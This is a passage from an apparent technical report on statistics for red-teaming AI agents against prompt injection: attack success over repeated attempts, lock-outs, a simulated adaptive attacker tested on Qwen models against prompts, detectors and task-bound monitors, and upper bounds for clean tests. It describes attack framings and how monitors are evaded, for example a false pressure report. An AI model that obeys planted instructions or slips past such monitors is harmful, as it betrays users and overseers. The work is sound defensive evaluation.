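Repetition alone could account for much of this contrast. A constant 1% chance of success per round gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds, and a constant 1.4% gives 19%. The wide variation between scenarios is a stronger reason to suspect that the attacker learns, because it should make repetition less productive than this formula predicts. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall but 60% of the time in one scenario, where attacks on GPT-5.4 and Gemini each succeeded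 7% of the time. A control that sent the same message 15 times would show how much the attacker gained by adapting. Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so part of a larger budget may be better spent on a second attacker than on more rounds with the first.

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and terminal. Their attacker studies each failure and records a general lesson for later attacks. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 24% of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, counting only attacks that also let the agent finish the user's task. The benchmark's fixed text succeeded in 4% and 0%, respectively. If the fixed text had one attempt per case, as is usual in such benchmarks,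 the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. Ten independent attempts at 4% would give a 34% success rate, higher than the attacker achieved against Opus 4.8.

The attempt number also means something different in this test. The attacker keeps one library of lessons for all 50 cases and updates it after every failure, so its first attempt on the last case may draw on dozens of earlier failures.

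### When the budget runs out

If a campaign has not succeeded after 200 queries, we know only that success would take more than 200, if it is possible at all. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. AttriGuard's result stayed flat between 200 and 500 attempts, which makes a success soon after 500 less likely, but that test also stopped at a budget, so it can't rule out a later success.

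Leaving out the censored campaigns distorts the average number of attempts to a success. AgentRedBench's successful attacks needed 1.67 attempts on average, but that figure excludes the roughly 700 campaigns that had not succeeded after five. A better guardrail could even lower the average. If it stopped every attack that needed more than one attempt but missed a few that worked on the first, the average would fall to one. ASR@*k* doesn't have this problem, because unsuccessful campaigns stay in the denominator.

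Estimating ASR takes more care when campaigns stop at different points. Suppose a tester starts ten campaigns. One succeeds at attempt 5, four stop at attempt 50 because the budget ran out, one succeeds at attempt 120, and four reach attempt 200 without success. Counting the four stopped campaigns as failures gives an ASR@200 of 2/10, or 20%. Dropping them gives 2/6, or 33%. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* instead includes each campaign for as long as it ran. At attempt 5, one of the ten campaigns succeeded, leaving 90% without a success. At attempt 120, one of the five still running succeeded, leaving an estimated four fifths of that 90%, or 72%, without a success. The estimated ASR@200 is therefore 28%.

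This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the attacker was to success. If the tester gave up on the four campaigns because they looked hopeless, 28% is probably too high.

A model can also project the curve past the budget. Feng and colleagues start from the observed ASR@*n* and use the fitted α to estimate the rate at a larger budget *N*:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* / *N*)^α.

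If the success rate is 30% within 100 attempts, the projected rate within 1,000 is 65% if α is 0.3 and 44% if α is 0.1. In their tests on chat models, projections from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request were at first less successful than an attack written by a trained model, but were more successful by the fifteenth attempt.

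The projection depends on how success rates are distributed below the lowest rate the test could measure. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the same model to chat attacks whose success was still rising after 100 attempts. Some requests succeeded nearly every time, and many never did. Even with an added group of tasks on which attacks never succeed, the model failed to reproduce the success rate observed at 100 attempts, so the study drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. Any tester can run a similar check. If a curve fitted to the first 20 attempts doesn't match the result at 100, it can't be relied on to project the result at 1,000.

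### Lock-outs and rate limits

The tester chooses *k*, the number of attempts, but in deployment the defender can limit it, for example by refusing further mail from a sender after several blocked calls. Anthropic notes that its test attackers have an advantage over real ones, who risk detection with each attempt and usually don't know the target system.

In the earlier example, the guardrail blocked 57 of the 60 forwarding calls that Ruth's assistant proposed, or 95%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 60 calls gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the mail server shuts the stranger out after the third block, the payroll file is forwarded only if one of the first three calls gets through. Limiting the attacker to fewer calls lowers the chance to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, even though the guardrail is no better at judging them.

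A campaign that stops because the tester's budget ran out is censored, since its outcome is unknown, but an attacker who is locked out has failed, at least from that address. Counting lock-outs as censored would overstate the risk in deployment, because the Kaplan–Meier estimate treats censored campaigns as if they could have continued.

A lock-out counts only the attempts the system detects. Messages that the assistant reads and ignores don't trigger a block, so the stranger can send any number of them. The limit also applies to each identity rather than each person. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, three attempts give a 3% chance, but a stranger who makes three attempts from each of 50 addresses gets 150 attempts and a 78% chance. A rate limit is weaker still, since allowing one message a day only spreads 200 attempts over 200 days. It reduces *k* if the attacker has a deadline, or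 if the delay gives somebody time to notice the attack.

Some attackers don't need to retry on the same target. Anthropic points out that one planted text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If the text works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, it will succeed about 20 times, and no single firm sees more than one attempt. For this attacker, the success rate per attempt matters more than ASR@*k*.

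If the deployed system locks attackers out after three blocked attempts, the tester should run the campaign with that lock-out in place and tell the attacker about it. Estimating the result from the start of a 200-attempt campaign works for an attacker who resends the same attack, but one who expects 200 attempts may spend the first few exploring. An attacker who can buy the same assistant can also practise on a private copy without the lock-out, then use the finished attack on the real target.

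## A simulated attacker checked against real models

Long campaigns against a real agent take many model runs, so a tester may simulate them with a formula in place of the language model. The results then depend on how well the formula describes a real model. In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues published a simulation of an adaptive attacker and measurements on two real models. Some of the measurements contradict the simulation's assumptions.

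### How the simulation works

The simulated agent has 12 tools. Five of them read emails, files, web pages and databases, and seven change something, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or adjusting industrial equipment. There are 13 tasks, each needing one to three tool calls. The attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads, to make it add a call or alter the next one. The monitors, the scorer and the attacker's search through possible arguments are working code, but a formula stands in for the model:

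probability of obeying = σ(*a* + *u* + *b* × *s* − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The strength of the attack is *s*, the protection from guardrails that act on the model is *d*, and *u* adjusts for the task. Aljumaily and colleagues set *a* to −1.1, *b* to 1, and *d* to 1.5 for a hardened prompt or 2.3 for one with marking. On a task with no adjustment, an attack of strength 2 persuades the model 71% of the time without a guardrail, 35% with the hardened prompt and 20% with marking added.

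The adaptive attacker gets up to 25 attempts at each task. With each attempt, its attack gets stronger and the guardrails that act on the model get weaker. On each attempt, the attacker tries three versions of the call's arguments and records which ones the monitor blocked. In a harsher test, the attacker controls the model completely, so the model always obeys and tries every attack in the library.

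| Guardrail | One disguised attack | Adaptive, up to 25 attempts | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and marking | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Simple argument checks | 15% | 85% | 92% |
| Stricter argument checks | 15% | 31% | 62% |
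| Task-bound monitor | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Task-bound monitor, marking and detector | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The task-bound monitor is the one with permissions tied to the task. It also restricts where confidential data can go.

### Which results the assumptions produce

The 100% rates for prompts, marking and detectors result largely from the assumption that guardrails weaken while attacks improve. A single disguised attack got past marking and a detector 6.6% of the time. If that rate were the same on every task, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time. The simulated attacker reached 99.8% within ten attempts. In another, simpler simulation by the same team, marking held the success rate to between about 22% and 45% under repeated attack. Aljumaily and colleagues attribute the difference between the two simulations to the assumed weakening.

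The monitors' results depend much more on code that actually ran. With 13 tasks, an 8% attack success rate is one task, 31% is four and 85% is eleven. After enough attempts the simulated model has obeyed on nearly every task, so the attack's success depends on whether the monitor's code lets any version of the harmful call through. Of 33 versions that would have caused harm, the allow-list let through 27, the simple argument checks 18, the stricter checks six and the task-bound monitor one.

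This part of the simulation also showed a difference between the simple and stricter argument checks that a static test would have missed. Both scored 15% against the single disguised attack, but against an attacker that varied the arguments, the simple check scored 85% and the stricter one scored 31%.

To see how much the assumed model mattered, Aljumaily and colleagues varied the baseline *a* from −4 to 4. The success rate of a single attack rose from 2% to 98% against the hardened prompt, but only from 0.5% to 7.7% against the task-bound monitor.

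However, the monitor and the scorer use the same definition of what the user has authorised, which is partly why the monitor blocks nearly everything the scorer would count as an attack. A deployed monitor could have gaps in its permissions. When each policy rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing, the average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

### Measuring how often a model obeys

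To check the formula, Aljumaily and colleagues asked the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarise a document containing a planted request for a harmless tool call. They wrote the request at six supposed levels of strength and collected 24 samples at each level, both with and without a hardened prompt.

| Attack level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 4% | 21% | 50% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
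| Hardened prompt | 0% | 17% | 46% | 4% | 8% | 0% |

Obedience peaked at level 2 and then collapsed, whereas the formula predicts that it rises with each level. If the formula were right, results this far from its predictions would occur about once in a billion tests. A fault in the fitting program is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because the program had roughly recovered the known settings of an artificial model.

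The levels behaved like separate attack families. At level 2, the planted text attributes the request to the document's owner, and at level 3 it is written as an urgent system notice. An attacker who moved from level 2 to level 3 would do much worse. Real attackers can improve with practice, but these measurements don't support modelling that improvement as movement up a single scale of attack strength.

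The hardened prompt also had a smaller effect than the simulation assumed. Across all levels, the model obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without the hardened prompt and 18 of 144 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only 24 samples, the 50% rate at level 2 has a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 69%. The low rates at levels 4 and 5 are even less informative, because only 58% and 50% of the replies contained a readable tool call. Nobody inspected the other replies to find out why they didn't. Aljumaily and colleagues also did not keep the raw log, so they reconstructed the counts from printed percentages.

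They projected from the measured rates that an attacker who knew level 2 worked best would have an 86% chance of getting the unguarded model to obey at least once in three attempts, and a 99.6% chance in ten. If the attacker kept sending the same prompt, the ten-attempt figure would fall to 93.6%, because some prompts work less reliably than others.

Aljumaily and colleagues then replaced the formula in the full simulation with the measured rates. With ten attempts and no guardrail, an attacker who knew the best family succeeded 99.8% of the time, and one who picked a family at random each time succeeded 84% of the time. With the task-bound monitor, the better-informed attacker's success rate stayed at 7.7%. Marking and a detector lowered that attacker's success rate from 99.8% to 86.5%, but that figure also assumes the detector catches 60% of attacks.

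### Ten projected attempts on real models

For the main check, Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the formula with real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the same tasks, scorer and monitors. Each guardrail faced 156 attacks per model. The same model also served as the detector, prompted to classify the text.

The table compares the original simulation with projections from these runs. For each guardrail, the attacker uses the family that works best over ten attempts.

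| Guardrail | Simulation, 10 attempts | 1.5B, 1 attempt | 1.5B, 10 attempts | 7B, 1 attempt | 7B, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 100% | 67% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Hardened prompt and marking | 100% | 52% | 84% | 44% | 60% |
| Marking and detector | 99.8% | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Stricter argument checks | 31% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
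| Task-bound monitor | 7.7% | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The simulation was roughly right about the hardened prompt, which retries overcame on both models, but wrong about marking and the detector, at least for these attacks. The projected rate was 38% on the smaller model, with a 95% interval of 15% to 61%, and zero on the larger one.

Aljumaily and colleagues used each task's observed success rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. They didn't run a ten-attempt campaign against either model, and the attacker in the calculation doesn't react to blocks or rewrite its attempts.

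The calculation may also understate the effect of plain repetition. The published percentages are consistent with four runs per task for each attack family. If an attack has a 20% chance of working on a task, all four runs will fail 41% of the time. The projection then treats the task as unbreakable, although at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The interval around the larger model's zero doesn't account for this, because it comes from resampling the observed runs, all of which failed.

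Switching between families sometimes beat staying with the best one. Against the hardened prompt, an attacker that picked a family at random for each attempt reached a projected 97% on the smaller model and 89% on the larger one, compared with 91% and 85% for the best single family. Different families broke different tasks, so switching gave the attacker a chance on tasks that the best single family never broke.

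The detector's effect on legitimate tasks also depended on the model. With marking and the detector, the larger model finished all its legitimate tasks, but the smaller one finished only 37%, down from 50% without a guardrail. The task-bound monitor raised the smaller model's completion rate to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised calls that the model made even without an attack. These rates come from 78 legitimate runs per guardrail and model, fewer than the 104 in the team's analysis plan.

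### Why the monitor's 7.7% does not grow

The task-bound monitor let through 12 of the 156 attacks (7.7%) on the larger model. All 12 came from one task, in which the agent writes a status report on pressure readings and the attacker wants it to include a false statement. The monitor allows the agent to write the report but can't check whether the report is true.

With 156 attacks spread over 13 tasks, each task had 12. The larger model therefore wrote the false report every time, while no attack succeeded on the other 12 tasks. The success rate for any number of attempts *k* is then

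ASR@*k* = (1 × 100% + 12 × 0%) / 13 = 7.7%.

More attempts can't raise the rate on a task that fails every time or when the monitor always blocks the repeated call. The simple retry formula, applied to the average of 7.7%, would have given about 55% after ten attempts.

The smaller model wrote the false report in only two of 12 attacks, so its overall rate was 1.3%. Retries do help the attacker against this model, because it may write the report on a later attempt, and the projected rate for the best family rises from 4% to 8% over ten attempts. The maximum is still one task in 13, because the monitor's code is the same for both models.

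That ceiling applies only to these tasks and attacks. A suite with more tasks like the pressure report would have a higher ceiling. New attacks could also use permitted actions that these didn't, and in the simulation, a compromised model with the whole attack library succeeded on 23% of tasks. A low harm score doesn't necessarily mean the damage is minor, because the study scores harm by tool. A false pressure report gets three points out of ten, the same as any other unauthorised file write.

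The larger model finished 99% of its legitimate tasks with or without the monitor. By contrast, when Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on the same model, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The benchmarks differ, but the source of the rules probably matters too. A language model wrote Progent's rules, while Aljumaily and colleagues' permissions matched their own tasks exactly.

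### Checking the scorer by hand

An automatic rule counted how often a model proposed the attacker's call. To check the rule, Aljumaily and Alseelawi each labelled the same two samples of 100 attacks by hand. Aljumaily, who wrote the rule, agreed with it on 97% of one sample and 96% of the other. Alseelawi, who labelled later without seeing the automatic labels or Aljumaily's, agreed with it on 100% and 99%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was at least 0.92 in all four comparisons.

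The rule originally counted an attack as obeyed if the agent read a secret file, even if it never sent the contents to the attacker. Aljumaily's first round of labels had led to a correction of this rule. Alseelawi's labels played no part in the correction, so they are the better check.

Most of the eight disputed cases concerned incomplete or altered versions of the attack. In one case, the model reported that the pressure was normal but did not use the attacker's exact words. Aljumaily counted this as obedience, but the rule did not. The scorer also counts a false report as a bypass only if it contains the exact phrase, so the smaller model may have written more than two false reports.

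Neither check covers replies that the harness couldn't read. Such replies ended 13% of attacks on the smaller model and 1% on the larger one, and some may have contained attempts to follow the attacker's instructions.

### A budget for human approval

A person might catch a false pressure report that fixed rules allow. Aljumaily and colleagues studied this only in simulation, where a formula also replaces the human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a forbidden call is

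*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93ⁿ,

where *L* is the average number of legitimate requests per task and *n* is the number of earlier attempts and approval requests. The reviewer thus becomes less reliable with a heavier workload and with repeated requests. At 0.6 legitimate requests per task, the reviewer catches the first forbidden call 74% of the time, but only 36% of the time after ten earlier requests.

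In the simulation, every call that could do severe harm goes to the reviewer. Less harmful changes, such as writing a file, also go to the reviewer once the agent has read untrusted content. Without a monitor, a compromised model always eventually got a severe action approved. An *approval budget* limits this by automatically refusing further requests after a fixed number in one episode.

| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Legitimate tasks completed |
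|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

Like the lock-out on Ruth's mail server, the budget works only by reducing the number of attempts. With the task-bound monitor in place, no severe action got through, with or without a budget. The reviewer helped there mainly by catching harmful uses of permitted calls, which cut the compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9%.

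No person reviewed calls in this study, so these percentages only reflect the assumed formula. The stranger could also use up the day's approval budget so that the system refuses a request Ruth needs, but the study doesn't cover denial of service.

### What an attacker could do to the detector

The detector's results are the least certain part of the comparison with real models. All the real runs used static attacks on small open models, and no attacker tried to optimise its text against the detector or the monitor.

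Other tests suggest that this omission matters. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents against planted instructions, most of them collected from live websites. The original texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. An attacker that revised them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, succeeded on 31% to 95%. Some of that increase may come from repetition alone, because each original text had only one attempt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers up to ten rounds of feedback from defences that included detectors, and the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

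The 0% for marking and the detector on Qwen2.5-7B therefore doesn't test the simulation's assumption that guardrails weaken as an attacker adapts.

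## Upper bounds when no bypass is observed

In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the monitor combined with marking and a detector let no attack through in 156 attempts on either model. A guardrail that never fails would produce that result, but so might one with a 1% bypass rate, which would get through 156 independent attempts without a bypass about 21% of the time. At a 5% rate, this would happen only about three times in 10,000. A test with no bypasses therefore can't show that the rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible.

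### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose that *n* attempts are independent and all have the same bypass rate *p*. The probability of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 156 attempts, the bound is 1.9%.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read or report complication rates of zero. They took it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and recommended it for samples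 larger than 30. With only ten attempts, the rule gives an upper bound of 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, so the shortcut is more cautious.

The 3 in the 3/*n* bound depends on the confidence level. At 90% confidence the bound is about 2.3/*n*, or 1.5% for 156 attempts, and at 99% it is about 4.6/*n*, or 2.9%.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if testers calculate exact bounds in many tests, at most 5% of those bounds will fall below the true bypass rate, whatever that rate is in each test. It does not mean that this particular guardrail's bypass rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.9%.

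Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 guardrails with 156 attempts each, and 990 are weak, with a bypass rate of 3%, while ten are strong, with a rate of 0.1%. About nine weak guardrails and nine strong ones will show no bypasses. The laboratory reports an upper bound of 1.9% for all 18 and is wrong about half of them. The method still stays within its stated error rate, because only about nine of the 1,000 bounds are too low. (Even one observed bypass raises a guardrail's bound to just above 3%.) But a customer who picks a guardrail with no observed bypasses has about a 50% chance of getting a weak one. To calculate that chance, the customer would need to know how common weak guardrails are, which can't be learned by testing a single guardrail, however many attempts are made.

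Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call the classical meaning of confidence "rather contrived" because it refers to a set of experiments that nobody has run. They prefer the Bayesian approach, which gives a probability for the rate itself but requires the tester to state a *prior*, a probability distribution for the rate before the test.

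A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* is easy to update, because after *n* attempts without a bypass the parameters become *a* and *b* + *n*. The *uniform prior* (*a* = *b* = 1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and gives a 95% upper limit of 1.9% after 156 attempts without a bypass. *Jeffreys' prior* (*a* = *b* = ½), another common default, puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Before any testing, it gives a 6.4% probability to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. The same 156 attempts rule out high rates but leave the extra weight near 0%, so the upper limit is lower, at 1.2%.

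### Comparing the methods on 0 of 156

The last column of the table lets readers compare the methods. It gives the probability of observing no bypasses in 156 attempts if the guardrail's true bypass rate equals the method's upper bound.

| Method | Upper limit | Chance of a clean test at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 1.9% | 5% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% (Clopper–Pearson) | 2.3% | 2.5% |
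| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Agresti–Coull, two-sided 95% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Bayesian 95%, uniform prior | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Bayesian 95%, Jeffreys' prior | 1.2% | 15% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 100% |

Clopper and Pearson's exact two-sided 95% interval, published in 1934, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no bypasses, the lower limit is zero and can't be too high, so only the error at the upper end remains. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that such an interval gives 97.5% confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the exact formula raises the upper limit from 1.9% to 2.3%.

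The Wilson interval approximates the distribution of the number of bypasses with a normal distribution. It includes each rate for which the observed count is plausibly close to the count that rate predicts. With no bypasses, its upper limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. This gives 3.84 / 159.84, or 2.4%. A one-sided version with *z* = 1.645 would give 1.7%, which is slightly too low because a guardrail with that bypass rate would block all 156 attempts 6.8% of the time, rather than 5%. The Agresti–Coull interval adds roughly two bypasses and two failed attacks to the data and then applies the normal approximation.

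When no bypass is observed, the criticism of the Clopper–Pearson interval in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives little reason to avoid this exact method. The paper calls the interval "wastefully conservative" and recommends Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 attempts and Agresti–Coull for more. Those recommendations come from comparing intervals over the whole range of rates, whereas a tester with no bypasses needs only the upper limit for a count of zero. For that case, Brown, Cai and DasGupta found the limit from Jeffreys' prior too small and proposed replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson limit, 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval.

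A tester could defend several of these methods, but has to choose one before seeing the data. Otherwise, the tester could report the same clean test as "below 1.2%" or "below 2.9%", depending on which result they prefer. The tester also has to decide in advance whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. If only the upper limit matters, as it usually does here, the one-sided exact bound is the direct choice.

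The number of attempts also has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a tester could start again after every bypass and report only the run that had none. If the true bypass rate is 1.9%, a single run of 156 attempts has a 5% chance of having no bypasses, but the chance that at least one of ten such runs has none is 40%.

### When the prior carries real information

Testers usually know something about a guardrail before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting that knowledge into the prior, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give different limits, as with the 1.9% and 1.2% here. Suppose an earlier version of a guardrail let through 12 of 300 attacks. If the tester starts from a uniform prior and counts those attempts in full, 156 clean attempts on the new version give an upper limit of 4.2%, more than twice the limit without the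 earlier evidence. That limit may be too high if the developer has fixed the fault, and the tester could give the old results less weight. Either way, the assumption is explicit, so readers can dispute it.

According to the same work, cautious upper bounds can mislead when used in a further calculation. Suppose Ruth's firm must choose between an old guardrail with ten bypasses in 1,000 attempts and a new one with none in 156. Their one-sided exact upper bounds are 1.7% and 1.9%, which favours the old guardrail, but the new one's bound is higher only because it has had fewer attempts. Under a uniform prior, the expected bypass rates are 1.1% and 0.6%, which favours the new guardrail.

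Adding bounds together causes a similar problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when an assessor combines several probabilities. Suppose a tester makes 156 attempts to misuse `send_email` and 156 to misuse `delete_file`, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on each bypass rate is 1.9%, and adding the two gives 3.8%. If the rates did sum to 3.8%, all 312 attempts would fail only about 0.25% of the time. Analysing the tests together gives a 95% upper bound of 1.9% on the sum.

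### Why some methods give an interval of zero width

The normal approximation, the formula in most introductory textbooks, gives the interval *p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed bypass rate and *n* is the number of attempts. With no bypasses, *p̂* is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If a guardrail's true bypass rate is 0.5%, about 46% of tests with 156 attempts will record no bypasses, and the interval from each of those tests will miss the true rate.

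A larger sample does not reliably fix this. Brown and colleagues calculated how often the supposed 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does 94.5% of the time with 591 attempts, but only 79.2% with 592. With the extra attempt, the upper limit for tests with exactly one bypass falls just below 0.5%, so the intervals from those tests no longer contain the true rate.

The ordinary *bootstrap* fails for a different reason. It treats the observed attempts as a stand-in for all possible attempts, draws many new samples from them with replacement, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting bypass rates as the interval. If all 156 observed attempts failed, every new sample also contains 156 failures, so the interval is 0% to 0% however many samples are drawn.

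Aljumaily and colleagues used the bootstrap for their projections over one, three and ten attempts, resampling the tasks and then the runs within each task. For the layered defence, which combines the monitor with marking and a detector, they report "0% (0–0)" for both models and for every number of attempts. Their Wilson interval for the same runs is 0–2% per attempt. The bootstrap interval wrongly shrinks to zero width here, and it does so again at the other extreme, where the unguarded larger model gets 100% (100–100).

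The 0–0 interval is more misleading when the layered defence is compared with the monitor alone. On the larger model, the monitor's rate is 8% (0–23). Its interval is wide because the one task that the monitor can't protect appears several times in some resamples and not at all in others. Both intervals come from the same 13 tasks, and another set could include a task that defeats the layered defence, so its rate is not known exactly, as the 0–0 interval implies. The exact or Wilson limit should replace that interval for the rate per attempt, though neither accounts for the small number of tasks.

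### How many clean attempts a test needs

Solving the exact formula for *n* gives the number of attempts without a bypass needed for a chosen upper bound *p*: *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Bound on the bypass rate | Clean attempts, 95% confidence | Clean attempts, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

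Lowering the upper bound tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts, while raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

These numbers apply only if no attempt bypasses the guardrail, and a fairly good guardrail will often let at least one through. If the true bypass rate is 0.5%, half the target of 1%, the chance of seeing no bypasses in 299 attempts is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than the 1% bound that the test supports.

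A tester who expects an occasional bypass can plan to allow one, which raises the number of attempts needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. But the tester can't run 299 attempts and extend the test to 473 only if a bypass occurs. That would give the guardrail two chances to pass, and a guardrail with a true bypass rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The bound also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for software that combine random test results with a prior and the distribution of inputs, so that an assessor can revise the estimate if the expected inputs change. An attacker can change the inputs deliberately. Suppose 136 of the 156 attempts presented the attack as already approved and 20 disguised it as a routine step. For an attacker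 who uses only the disguise, the bound has to be calculated from those 20 attempts, which gives 14%.

### From a single attempt to a campaign

A bound of 1.9% per attempt sounds low, but the retry formula turns it into a much higher bound for a campaign of *k* independent attempts:

upper bound on ASR@*k* = 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*).

With *n* = 156 attempts without a bypass and *k* = 10 further attempts, the upper bound on the chance of at least one bypass is 17%. It reaches 50% at 36 further attempts and 95% at 156. A clean test therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of a bypass in a second series of the same length.

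The 17% is an upper bound, and estimates of the probability are lower. After *n* attempts without a bypass, a uniform prior gives a probability of *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1) that at least one of the next *k* attempts succeeds, or 6% for ten attempts. Jeffreys' prior gives about 3%. A developer who has to promise a maximum can use the 17%, but the smaller figures are better for estimating expected losses.

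If the developer wants to promise at most a 1% chance of a bypass in a ten-attempt campaign, the rate per attempt has to be below about 0.1%, which takes 2,981 clean attempts to show. Running 299 clean campaigns of ten attempts each supports the same promise with almost the same number of attempts, 2,990. This approach requires only that the campaigns be independent of each other, so an attacker may learn within each one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds for use after failure-free tests, and these bounds account for doubts about independence.

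### What failure-free testing cannot show

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long had to interpret tests without failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and assume that its failure rate is constant. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe the assessor's belief before the test. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge, this becomes *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Guardrail tests behave in the same way. Under a uniform prior, 156 clean attempts leave a 50% chance of at least one bypass in the next 156.

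Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. But an assessor with no prior knowledge would need to observe a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that the next billion hours would also be failure-free.

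A strong prior can close the gap only if it already assumes most of the answer. If *a* is 1, the median time to the next failure is *b* + *t*₀. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours and tests for 1,000 hours must start with *b* at 999,000, so the test contributes a thousandth of the final figure. Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence could justify such a prior, including the record of similar products, the quality of the development process and formal proofs. They concluded that this evidence could support somewhat stronger claims, but nothing close to the aircraft requirement. Under the more modest UK nuclear guidelines of the time, the assumed probability that safety-critical software would fail each time it had to act was never below 1 in 10,000.

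A guardrail test is easier to scale than a flight test because a tester can run many copies of an agent at once. Bounding the bypass rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no bypass, which may be affordable. Bounding it at one in a million takes about three million, which could still be inexpensive for a deterministic monitor tested without a model. But three million calls count as three million attempts only if they are a fair sample of the calls that attackers will make, and nobody has a list of those calls to sample from.

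Earlier test results also count for less once the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program. If a developer adds a rule after a bypass or replaces the model, the count of attempts without a bypass restarts at zero, and the earlier attempts become prior evidence about a similar system.

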